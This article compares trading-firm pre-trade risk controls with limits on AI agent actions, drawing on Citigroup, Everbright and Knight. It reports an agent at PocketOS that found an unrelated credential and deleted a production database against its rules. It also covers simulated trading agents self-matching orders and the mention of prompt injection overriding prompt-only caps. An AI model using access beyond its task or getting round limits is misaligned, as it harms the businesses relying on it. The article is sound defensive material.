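| Item | How an old one can take effect | How to check that it is gone |
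|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Code adds an old passage to the text the model receives. | Save the complete text that reaches the model and compare it with the approved version. |
| **Tool definitions** | The harness still accepts a tool's name after the description has gone. | Send a call with the old name straight to the harness, which should refuse it. |
| **Scheduled jobs** | A nightly job starts the agent with last year's instructions. | Read the list of jobs on the live scheduler, including monthly and yearly ones. |
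| **Stored memory** | The agent retrieves a note about an old policy and follows it. | Search the notes for old names and rules, then repeat a task that used to retrieve them. |
| **Model aliases** (names such as "latest" that stand for a particular model version) | An alias still points to a retired model, or moves to a new one without a release. | Record the exact version that answers each request. |
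| **Credentials** | A forgotten key still permits an action that no current tool needs. | Try the key at the service that issued it, which should reject it. |

Old credentials are the best thing to remove first. An agent that can read files may find a forgotten key and use it, as happened in the deletion at PocketOS, a software company. Once a key is revoked, it won't work, whichever prompt, job or note led the agent to try it.

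Each item needs an expiry date and a named owner who knows what it is for. On that date, the owner either deletes the item or renews it and records the reason. Many credentials can expire automatically, but a paragraph in a prompt can't, so the release process has to check its date and hold the release if the date has passed. Items without an owner are good candidates for deletion, but someone should first check the logs for rare uses, such as a job that runs once a year.

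To delete an item, the owner first redirects or stops whatever still calls it, and finishes or cancels tasks in progress. The owner then revokes any credential that only this item needs and removes the item and any copies that a restart could reload.

The final step is to try the old path and confirm that it fails. The tester should send the call directly to the harness, then to the outside service. Asking the agent to use the retired tool is a poor test because the model may call it in one run but not in another, so a tool that still works can appear to be disabled.

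### A refund tool whose name is reused

Suppose a shop's agent has a tool called `issue_refund`, which pays customers immediately. After some expensive mistakes, the shop decides that a person must approve every refund. Its developers write a new tool that only adds a request to a queue for staff. They keep the name `issue_refund` because the prompts already contain it. Since staff will check each request, the developers instruct the agent to call the tool whenever a customer reports damage.

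The shop runs eight copies of the harness, and one still has the old code. If the shop receives 2,400 damage reports a day and the average refund is £40, that copy handles about 300 of the reports and pays out £12,000 a day without approval. Its calls look normal in the logs because they have the same name and fields as calls on the other seven copies. The new instruction also makes the error larger, because the agent now asks for refunds it would once have questioned.

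Saved notes can also cause errors when a tool is replaced. If the old tool took amounts in pence and the new one takes pounds, an agent that follows an old note and enters 4000 for a £40 kettle will request £4,000, and a busy member of staff might approve it.

A safer release would name the new tool `request_refund_review`. The copy with the old code would not recognise that name, so it would reject the call and the customer would have to wait. The engineer who owns `issue_refund` can then retire it. The engineer searches for the old name, finds a nightly job that retries failed refunds, and switches it to the new tool. Next, the engineer gives the staff's approval system a separate key that the agent cannot read, and revokes the key that let the agent pay customers. Finally, the engineer deletes the old tool and adds its name to a reserved list, which the harness checks whenever someone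 registers a tool.

To test the result, the engineer sends each of the eight copies an `issue_refund` call for 1p on a test order, and tries the revoked key at the payment provider. All nine attempts should fail. If anything calls the old name later, the harness should refuse the call and alert the engineer, because some prompt, note or job must still contain that name. The alert has to go to someone who will read it, which did not happen with Knight's 97 emails.

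### Keeping a fallback that works

Deleting an old tool or prompt removes a possible fallback if its replacement fails. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) similarly defends kill switches, arguing that systems will always end up behaving in unexpected ways and that operators cope better when they have more ways to change a running system. Cloudflare's switch had helped contain several earlier incidents. NASA asks engineers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of leaving unused code in place before they decide whether to remove it.

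This is a good argument for fallbacks that work, but an untested fallback may be just another stale code path. Cloudflare had good reason to trust its switch but had not tested it on every type of rule. A team that wants to keep a fallback should therefore treat it as part of the current system, give it an owner and an expiry date, and test it for every release. Those tests should use current prompts, data and credentials, because a fallback can break when the system around it changes.

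A simple fallback also helps. If the shop's refund agent fails, a form that passes complaints to staff is safer than an old tool that can pay customers. The shop could send a few real complaints through the form each week to test the software and give staff practice. If nobody has time for this, the shop should not count on the form in an emergency.

Developers normally keep past versions of their code in an archive, so they can delete a function from live servers and still recover it later. Returning to an old version has its own risks, but a stray flag cannot start code that exists only in an archive.

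### Learned behaviour cannot be inventoried

An inventory covers what people have written or configured, but it can't list everything a model might do, because learned behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. New wording may bring out behaviour that no earlier test revealed. None of the eleven instructions that xAI published mentioned Jews or Hitler, so what the model wrote about them came from its training or from the posts it was reading. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first learn from unfiltered online data and do not precisely understand their system prompts.

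Deleting an instruction therefore removes one trigger but leaves the behaviour in the model. Before xAI published its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer expected a real fix to require retraining and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Retraining can also cause problems. Mowshowitz discusses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts to give them in other areas too.

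As a practical substitute for an inventory, the team can test the agent after every change of wording. It can keep a fixed set of past conversations, including hostile ones, run each several times, and compare the tool calls as well as the replies. For example, an instruction to keep customers happy might lead the shop's agent to reply politely but issue far too many refunds.

Tests of a new prompt can miss rare failures. If the prompt causes a bad refund in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 independent conversations has about a 61% chance of finding no bad refunds (0.999 to the power of 500). A shop can prevent the agent from paying such refunds by revoking the key it needs to issue them, even though the shop cannot delete the agent's tendency to try.

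## Limits checked before each trade

No clean-up finds every dangerous function before a release, and new code brings its own faults. So trading firms also rely on pre-trade controls, which protect them whether a bad order came from stale code, a repeated message or a person who typed in the wrong box. But somebody has to choose each limit, connect it to the right system and keep it up to date. Citigroup in 2022 and the Chinese broker Everbright Securities in 2013 both had limits but still sent out orders worth billions of dollars more than intended.

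### What each check compares

A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference price, usually the current market price. If a stock is trading at $20, a 5% collar rejects orders to buy above $21 or sell below $19. A maximum order size caps the number of shares in an order, and a maximum order value caps their total price. Firms need both, because 10,000 shares cost $20,000 at $2 each but $5 million at $500 each.

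These checks apply to one order at a time, so they would have done little to stop Knight's many small orders. Other checks cover several orders together. A duplicate check compares an order with recent ones. A message-rate limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system may send in a given period. A position limit caps how much of a security a trader or firm may hold, and an aggregate threshold caps total exposure across all securities. Brokers call this threshold a credit threshold for a customer and a capital threshold for their own trading.

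In the US, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to run many of these checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out the rule and the SEC's reasons for it. The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It covers the checks on orders in Article 15 and also requires live alerts and post-trade controls.

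| Check | SEC Rule 15c3-5(c) | RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price collar** | Reject orders that exceed appropriate price parameters, singly or over a short period. | Block or cancel orders outside set prices, singly and over a period. |
| **Maximum order size and value** | Reject orders that exceed appropriate size parameters. | Set a maximum volume and a maximum value. |
| **Duplicate check** | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates. | No duplicate check as such, but a strategy must switch off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it. |
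| **Message-rate limit** | Not named. | Cap the messages that submit, change or cancel orders. |
| **Position limit** | Set finer thresholds by sector or security where appropriate. | Control exposure by client, instrument, trader, desk or firm where appropriate. |
| **Aggregate threshold** | Set one for each customer and for the broker itself, and reject orders that would exceed it. | Set market and credit limits that reflect the firm's capital, strategy and experience. |

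Neither rule sets numerical limits. The SEC requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for the firm's business, and the EU text refers to "uncommonly large" orders. This flexibility is sensible because an order that is normal for a large bank could ruin a small broker. But it also allows a firm to have every check in the table and still set the limits too high to stop a harmful order.

### Why orders that are still waiting must count

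An aggregate limit has to count outstanding orders, which are those the firm has sent but the exchange has not yet executed. Before each new order, the check adds the value already executed, the value outstanding and the value of the new order. If the sum exceeds the limit, the check rejects the new order. When an order executes, its value moves from outstanding to executed, and when someone cancels an order, its value comes off the total.

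Suppose a firm has a limit of $1 million, and a faulty system sends a $100,000 order every hundredth of a second. Each order executes, but the report takes half a second to come back. If the check counts only reported executions, its total reaches $1 million when the tenth report arrives, after 0.59 seconds. By then the system has sent 59 orders worth $5.9 million. If the check counts orders as they leave, it rejects the eleventh, and the firm cannot owe more than $1 million.

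The problem also arises when trading is slower. If the firm has executed $300,000 of trades and has $600,000 of orders waiting, a check that counts only executed trades would allow another $200,000 of orders. A small price move could then cause all the waiting orders to execute, bringing the firm's total to $1.1 million.

One commenter on the SEC's proposal asked for a limit that counted only executions and blocked further orders once the firm had exceeded it. The SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly in electronic markets. RTS 6 likewise requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

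The commenters had a point about firms that cancel most of their orders, because counting every order in full greatly overstates what such a firm is likely to owe. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount outstanding orders if a reasonable model shows that few of them will execute. If about 10% usually execute, a broker might count a $100,000 order as $10,000, so a $1 million threshold would allow $10 million of outstanding orders.

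The 10% used in this method comes from days when the system worked, but a malfunctioning system may send orders that all execute at once, and the firm would then owe $10 million. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking their models' accuracy, but a model can be accurate every day until the fault appears. A second cap that counts orders in full would guard against this, even if the firm had to set it several times higher.

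### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, Citigroup's London trading company received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a global share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders sent together. A tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. Two British regulators later described what followed, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in its *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

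PTE had one box for the value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created 349 orders with a total value of $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used -1 as the price and the field showed -58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

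At 08:56, PTE displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 came from hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 came from soft blocks, which the trader could. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down, and only the orders that had hit a hard block were cancelled. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

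| Stage | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The trader meant to sell one basket. | $58 million |
| Entered | PTE created 349 orders. | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | PTE stopped 58 orders. | $248 billion |
| Confirmed | The trader approved the other 291. | $196 billion |
| Arrival at the algorithm | Missing data and closed markets stopped seven more. | $7 billion |
| During trading | Automatic controls suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders, most of them after they had begun to execute. | $163 billion |
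| Sold | Exchanges executed part of 283 orders. | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's trading algorithm limited the damage because it had split the orders into slices to sell over the whole day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Citigroup was partly lucky, because the trader had picked this strategy for a $58 million basket. A strategy designed to sell quickly could have put far more on the market before the controls reacted.

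An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

Citigroup also had staff to watch for such orders once they were live. The desk that monitored its own traders' orders was on scheduled leave and handed over at 08:48 to a desk that normally watched orders from outside clients. Eight minutes later, 284 alerts arrived within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million, and the monitoring system showed that all the orders came from one trader. The person covering did not escalate the alerts. As prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

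A second team watched for disorderly trading across the firm, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had already found the mistake at 09:07, after opening a risk system to check a colleague's booking, which showed a short position of $800 million instead of a long one of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

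### Hard blocks, soft blocks and missing data

The hard blocks in PTE applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket the trader meant to sell would have been worth about $166,000, so the value limit was about 12,000 times higher. The desk no doubt sold bigger baskets on other days, but hardly 12,000 times bigger. Three days after the error, Citigroup cut the value limit to $250 million.

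The lower limit would not have been enough on its own. If each of the 291 orders that passed had been worth just under $250 million, the basket would still have totalled about $73 billion. The desk also needed a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never installed it in London. According to the FCA, that block would have cancelled the whole basket.

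A hard block that compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume would also have stopped everything, and London already had one at 95% of that volume. That block covered only orders sent directly to the router, and this basket went through the algorithms. Citigroup added both blocks on 13 May.

A hard block has to be set above the largest trade the firm might want to make, so it cannot stop smaller mistakes. If the trader had entered $580 million by typing one zero too many, the $4 billion block would not have stopped the order. Soft blocks are meant to catch mistakes of this size, and London had one for baskets above $100 million.

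That soft block triggered on 2 May, but without a price feed it could not calculate the basket's value. It produced a message that the value could not be found, which according to the PRA was at the bottom of the 711 lines. The firm had to decide in advance what a check should do when it lacks data. PTE only gave a warning when the value was unknown, but it should have rejected the basket until the value was known. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), by FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, similarly recommends that a system not send an order if nobody has set a maximum order size for the instrument.

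The design of the pop-up, which both regulators blamed, was only part of the cause. A shorter list with the largest problem at the top would certainly have been better, but the final box did show $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader approved it. People who have just checked a number, or think they have, do not read the next box carefully. They may also be used to dismissing warnings. After an earlier release caused a small loss on the same desk in November 2020, the trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

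A soft block is stronger if a second person has to approve the override or the trader has to type in the total value. At the least, someone should review overrides afterwards. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring them in PTE.

### Everbright's orders and the checks they missed

Everbright's error began in software. On 16 August 2013, its Strategic Investment Division was trading on the difference between the price of an index fund and the prices of the shares in it. Ouyang's *光大乌龙指* explains that when the fund costs more than its shares, a trader can buy the shares, exchange them for units of the fund and sell the units immediately. The gap closes quickly, so a program places the orders.

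At 11:05 a.m. the program created 26,082 buy orders in two seconds, according to Everbright's account in Shanghai Daily's *Stock surge blamed on flaws in the system*. The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), and the exchange executed 7.27 billion yuan of them. The Shanghai Composite Index jumped almost 6% within two minutes.

The most detailed report is Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013), though much of it relies on unnamed sources. An Everbright executive told Caixin that the program was designed to send its orders again if it heard nothing back from the order-execution system for 150 seconds. Repeating orders is normally harmless if something further along rejects the copies. Here, three checks that could have done so were missing or did not apply:

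- **The division's own limit.** Everbright had allocated it 80 million yuan for the day, but neither the program nor the execution system enforced the figure. Everbright had built the first and bought the second, and it and the supplier each blamed the other for leaving the component out.
- **A check against available funds.** The system had no stage that compared orders with the money the firm had for them, according to a source who knew it.
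- **The firm's central risk control.** It was supposed to cover all of Everbright's trading, but the division's orders went straight to the exchange. A member of the investigation told Caixin that the central system would have stopped them.

China's securities regulator blamed the Everbright glitch on "program call errors and quota control failure", in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Its investigators also found that the Everbright division involved had never been part of the firm's internal risk control system, Chen (2013) reported in *Error costs Everbright millions*. The trading system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days, and testing had been too limited to reveal its flaws.

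The orders averaged about 900,000 yuan, so a cap on individual orders would probably not have stopped them. An enforced limit of 80 million yuan on their total value would have stopped the program after about 89 orders, if it counted orders when they were sent. If it counted only executed orders, and these were executed at an even rate over two minutes, the total would have passed 80 million yuan after about 1.3 seconds. By then the program would have sent about 17,000 orders worth about 15 billion yuan.

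Knight's $2 million limit had failed in a similar way a year earlier because it wasn't connected to the router. Everbright's traders also had no working way to stop the program. A source told Caixin that the traders pulled out the internet cable and then the power cord.

### Where in the chain a check belongs

An order can pass through checks at the trader's desk, the broker and the exchange. FIA recommends a maximum order size at all three because each limit has a different purpose. The trader's limit reflects how much the trader wants to risk, the broker's reflects what the customer can pay for, and the exchange's protects the market from orders too large for it to absorb. European rules also require exchanges to run their own price collars and limits on order value and volume, as the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out. In the US, brokers must control their own checks rather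 than leave them to customers.

Exchanges are a poor substitute for the earlier checks because they have less information. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* points out that all of Everbright's orders complied with the exchange's rules on price and quantity. When they reached the exchange, they looked much like 100,000 clients each buying 70,000 yuan of shares. The exchange checked that sellers owned their shares, but it left brokers and banks to check that buyers had the money. Only Everbright knew that the division's limit was 80 million yuan.

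Within a firm, at least one check has to come after the last component that can multiply or change an order. Knight's router was such a component. A firm can easily lose this final check, as a less well-known failure at Citigroup shows. In January 2021, Citigroup's equities business asked for router checks to be removed because its algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, already ran them earlier in the chain. The request was reasonable, since both systems applied the same test to parent orders. But because of a bug, the change also switched off the router's duplicate check on child orders, along with its volume and price checks.

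Nothing went wrong for about four months. In May 2021 the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second, and it had generated 1,066,493 of them by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitoring teams had received no alert because the alerts came from the checks that were off. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never sent test orders through the whole chain. Citigroup would have found the fault if, after the January change, it had sent a duplicate child order through the router and checked that it was rejected.

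A single check on the total is also hard to build when orders leave by several routes. The SEC lets a broker divide the limit instead. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 at each, which keeps the total within the limit even if the five checks share no data. But the broker cannot use spare room at one exchange for orders at another. An order for $300,000 of shares on one exchange would be blocked, although it is less than a third of the customer's total limit.

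### Who may raise a limit, and for how long

Firms sometimes have to change their limits. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, prices were swinging so widely that Citigroup's Electronic Execution desk raised one of its limits from 5% to 15%. The desk's control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by more than this limit since the order arrived. The old limit would probably have interrupted many sound orders.

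Nobody reviewed the 15% threshold, set in 2020, when markets calmed down. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold on 6 May. If the desk had given the 15% threshold an expiry date in 2020, the software could have restored the old level automatically, and anyone who wanted to keep the higher one would have had to justify it.

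RTS 6 restricts when a firm can send an order that its own checks have blocked. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. The limit does not change, so the next order goes through the same check.

FIA also advises that people who do not trade should manage position limits where possible. Traders have an interest in higher limits, and they may not know that they need permission to change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 were increases. The written policy was little use while the software let traders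 change the value. Pressure to keep trading can also lead to worse decisions during an incident, as when Goldman Sachs staff lifted circuit breakers in the middle of an options error in August 2013.

### False rejections and delay

Every check sometimes stops an order that the customer wanted. Duplicate checks are especially prone to this because child orders, the smaller orders that make up a large one, often look alike. Ten orders for 100 shares each of the same stock may be a fault or the normal way to buy 1,000. Brokers objected to the US rule on these grounds, and the SEC answered that they should consider the type of customer and its trading history. A check tuned this way lets more good orders through, but someone has to keep the history up to date.

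Frequent false alarms also weaken soft blocks. Suppose a firm sends a million orders a day and its checks wrongly flag one in 10,000. Staff then dismiss about 2,100 false warnings in a month of 21 trading days. If there is one real error that month, a trader who overrides every warning without reading it will be right 99.95% of the time. To make the warnings worth reading, the firm has to issue fewer of them, even if it misses a few small errors.

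Rejecting an order can cause a loss when orders depend on one another. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase and split it in two, and the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A check that recognises linked orders can reject all of them together, as the New York desk's basket block did. PTE's hard blocks on individual orders could leave a trader with part of a hedge.

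Checking orders also takes time. An engineer told Caixin that skipping the verification stage cuts the time needed to place an order by more than half. Traders at other Chinese firms had noticed that Everbright nearly always beat them to the same stock, and industry insiders said it was not the only firm to gain time this way. A compulsory check slows every firm, so those that check their orders don't lose trades to firms that skip this step.

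The error cost Everbright 194 million yuan on the day. According to CNN Money's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013), regulators then fined the firm 523 million yuan ($85.5 million) for selling shares and betting against the index before telling the market about its mistake. Together, the loss and the fine came to almost six times the division's 2012 profit of 124 million yuan.

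## Limits checked before each agent action

An AI agent's tool call has fields, just as a trading order does. A refund request, for example, contains an order number and an amount, so software can check it against limits before it leaves the harness. Trading limits therefore carry over fairly well to agents that pay or trade, but less well to agents that can delete data. In April 2026, for example, an agent erased PocketOS's production database with one call.

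### Five trading limits translated

The table shows five trading limits adapted for an agent that issues refunds. Permitted products are the securities a trader or customer may trade.

| In trading | For an agent | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum order size** | Per-action cap | Reject any refund above $200. | Several smaller refunds on the same order |
| **Capital threshold** | Cumulative budget | Reject refunds that would take the total above $5,000, including those in progress. | Harm that costs no money, such as a deleted record |
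| **Duplicate check** | Unique request identifier | Refuse to pay twice for the same identifier. | A repeat that arrives with a new identifier |
| **Message-rate limit** | Action-rate limit | Allow at most 20 refunds a minute. | A slow error, or a single severe one |
| **Permitted products** | Permitted tools and targets | Allow only the refund tool, and only for this shop's orders. | A refund on the wrong order |

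A trading firm's duplicate check cannot reliably tell whether a repeated order is intentional, but an agent's request can carry an identifier that shows whether it duplicates an earlier one. Suppose the harness builds the identifier from the order number, the item and the word "refund". If the payment provider's confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, the second request has the same identifier, and the provider returns the first result without paying twice. The harness has to build the identifier because the model might produce a different one on its second attempt. Generating a random identifier for each call would not prevent duplicates either, since an agent stuck in a loop would get a new one every time.

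The table leaves out the price collar, but a refund also has a reference value, which is the amount the customer paid. A check that reads this amount from the shop's records will reject a $200 refund for a $40 kettle, even though $200 is within the cap. The agent must not be able to edit those records, or it could raise the reference value.

Robinhood already lets customers restrict the capital and assets that an agent can access, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. The capital restriction is a cumulative budget, and the asset restriction is a list of permitted targets.

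A list of permitted tools can go out of date when the tools change. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that an approved tool server can add an action that writes data after someone has reviewed the server. The list should therefore name individual actions, and the check should reject any action not on it.

### Estimating the exposure

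Before a release, a team can estimate how much an agent could lose if it made the largest permitted mistake as fast as its limits allow:

**Exposure = actions per minute × maximum value per action × minutes until stopped**

An agent that can issue 20 refunds a minute, each up to $200, can pay out $4,000 a minute. If staff take 15 minutes to notice and stop it, it could pay out $60,000. With a cumulative cap of $5,000, an agent paying at that rate reaches the cap after 25 refunds, or 75 seconds, and the check rejects the next one.

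The time is the hardest factor to predict. Fifteen minutes may be realistic on a weekday afternoon, but if the fault starts at 11 p.m. and nobody looks until 7 a.m., the exposure without a cap is $1.92 million. The rate is easier to reduce. If the shop normally pays 600 refunds a day, averaging $40, and its busiest hour brings about 90 of them, a limit of five a minute would be more than three times the peak rate and would cut the 15-minute exposure to $15,000.

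A cumulative cap works even if nobody is watching, but it must apply over a set period. If the $5,000 cap is hourly, the agent can still pay out $40,000 in eight hours overnight. A lower cap at night, when few customers write, would reduce this amount. The cap will sometimes be too low for legitimate payouts, such as after the shop sells a faulty batch of kettles. Someone authorized to raise it would then have to do so for the day.

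The total must include refunds that the provider has not yet confirmed, just as a trading limit counts orders waiting at an exchange. Copies of an agent need a shared total, because eight copies with a cap of $5,000 each can pay out $40,000. The check must also reserve each amount before the refund is sent. Otherwise two copies can each read a total of $4,800, each send a $200 refund, and bring the total to $5,200. A shop that cannot build a shared counter could split the $5,000 cap into $625 for each of the eight copies, as brokers split limits across exchanges.

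The estimate holds only for payment routes where the limits apply. If the agent finds another way to pay customers, the most it can pay is whatever that route allows.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

If the $200 cap were only written into the system prompt, the agent would still be able to exceed it, and a prompt injection could lead it to do so. A check in ordinary code gives the same result whenever it receives the same request, and instructions in an email can't override it.

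In Alice's podcast interview *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, Phil Venables says that banks put independent checks, such as circuit breakers, around their high-frequency trading algorithms and can block an algorithm that misbehaves. Venables, who was chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs for 17 years and later at Google Cloud, argues that companies should put similar controls around AI agents, outside both the model and the agent.

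Venables would also build controls into the systems that agents use, such as a payment gateway or a stock-ordering system. Companies already do this for employees, because they do not rely on every employee behaving correctly. This also helps companies that buy agents from outside suppliers, since they may have little control over the supplier's harness but can still control their own payment system.

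### What a gate prevented in simulated trading

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with enforced checks. The researchers built a simulated exchange and ran 1,680 sessions with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the current prices, its own waiting orders and the reasons for any rejections, and it replied with new orders. It had to either buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply or act as a market maker. Some sessions had a one-sentence reminder about conduct in the prompt, and some had a gate that could reject orders before they reached the exchange.

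All the conduct alerts came from self-matches, in which an agent's new order trades with one of its own waiting orders. Such trades can make a market look busier than it is. As a market maker, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions with neither the gate nor the reminder, in 2 of 30 with only the reminder, and in none with the gate.

The gate rejected 16 of Sonnet's orders because they would have caused self-matches, but it had not improved the model's choices, and a firm that counted only alerts would have missed the problem. Similarly, if a shop blocks refunds above $200 and raises an alarm for refunds above $300, the alarm will never sound, however often the agent attempts one. The shop also has to look at rejected attempts. Venables told Alice that when a system keeps rejecting an agent's requests, someone should find out whether the agent has the wrong permissions or is attempting something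 it should not do.

Both kinds of control reduced trading. Haiku rarely caused self-matches even without the reminder, which reduced its trading as a market maker by about a fifth with no detectable fall in alerts. The gate reduced Sonnet's trading in that role by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against waiting orders at more than two prices on the same side, and only nine broke the cap on their total size. Raising the cap would therefore have recovered little of the lost trading. The firm could know this only if it had logged the reason for each rejection.

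The cap on total size mattered more in a test with a scripted trader. A check on individual orders would have rejected one order for 60 lots, but it accepted six orders for 10 lots each at the same price in all 40 simulated markets. The cap allowed about 20 lots in total, enough for only two of the six orders. An agent that splits a $1,000 refund into five refunds of $200 gets past a per-action cap in the same way.

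This cap barely affected scripted traders filling ordinary orders. When Nandi and colleagues halved it, one of these traders filled 20 percentage points less of its order, and large market makers could hardly trade at all. The original cap did not stop deliberate manipulation. A search program looked for order patterns that would move the price without setting off the conduct alerts. The best patterns it found under the cap kept roughly 60% of the gain available without a cap, though the searches were unstable and the comparison is rough. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all 2,400 sessions that used them, but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate market maker.

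The simulator had only one trading account under test and one security, both models came from the same company, and 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to live trading. The gate's advantage over the reminder is more likely to hold, because the gate is designed to reject self-matching orders from any model.

### Trading agents without outside limits

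Most academic designs for trading agents lack limits that are checked before each action. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 designs, and none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, a decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the model. The paper on another design, QuantAgent, described a separate risk agent, but the released code did not include it.

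A paper may omit a control that a working system has. None of the seven releases could send an order to a broker, so a limit would have had nothing to block. The risk arises when someone connects this code to a live account. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and anyone who connects it to a broker has to add the limits.

Wang and Saxena also simulated what could happen without such limits. They gave three language models a stock position and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything in response to a real hoax from 2000, a press release that cut the market value of the US company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs, but automatic halts and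 hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. The simulation assumes that hundreds of agents hold the same stock and react to the same headline, which may overstate the danger for most stocks.

### How an agent at PocketOS got round the limits

A check outside the model offers no protection if the agent can go around it. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a key, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command,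 which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Crane and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree that the agent found a Railway API token by itself and used it to delete a database volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to the production environment and that the agent had deleted production code, but the first-hand accounts do not support this.

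Crane and Railway differ on whether a narrower token was available. Crane complained that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had account scope, the broadest kind. He conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Narrower tokens did exist, but they restrict where a user can act, and Crane needed one that restricted which actions were possible. A production-environment token created to manage domains could probably still have deleted the production database.

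Written rules did not prevent the deletion. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. Read literally, this rule did not cover deleting a volume. Crane rightly concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", but even an enforced rule would have needed wording that covered volumes.

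Four of the five limits in the table would have allowed the deletion, because it had no price, used no budget, repeated nothing and was a single call. The fifth, a list of permitted tools and targets, could have stopped it, but only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a working token, so it did not need a Railway tool.

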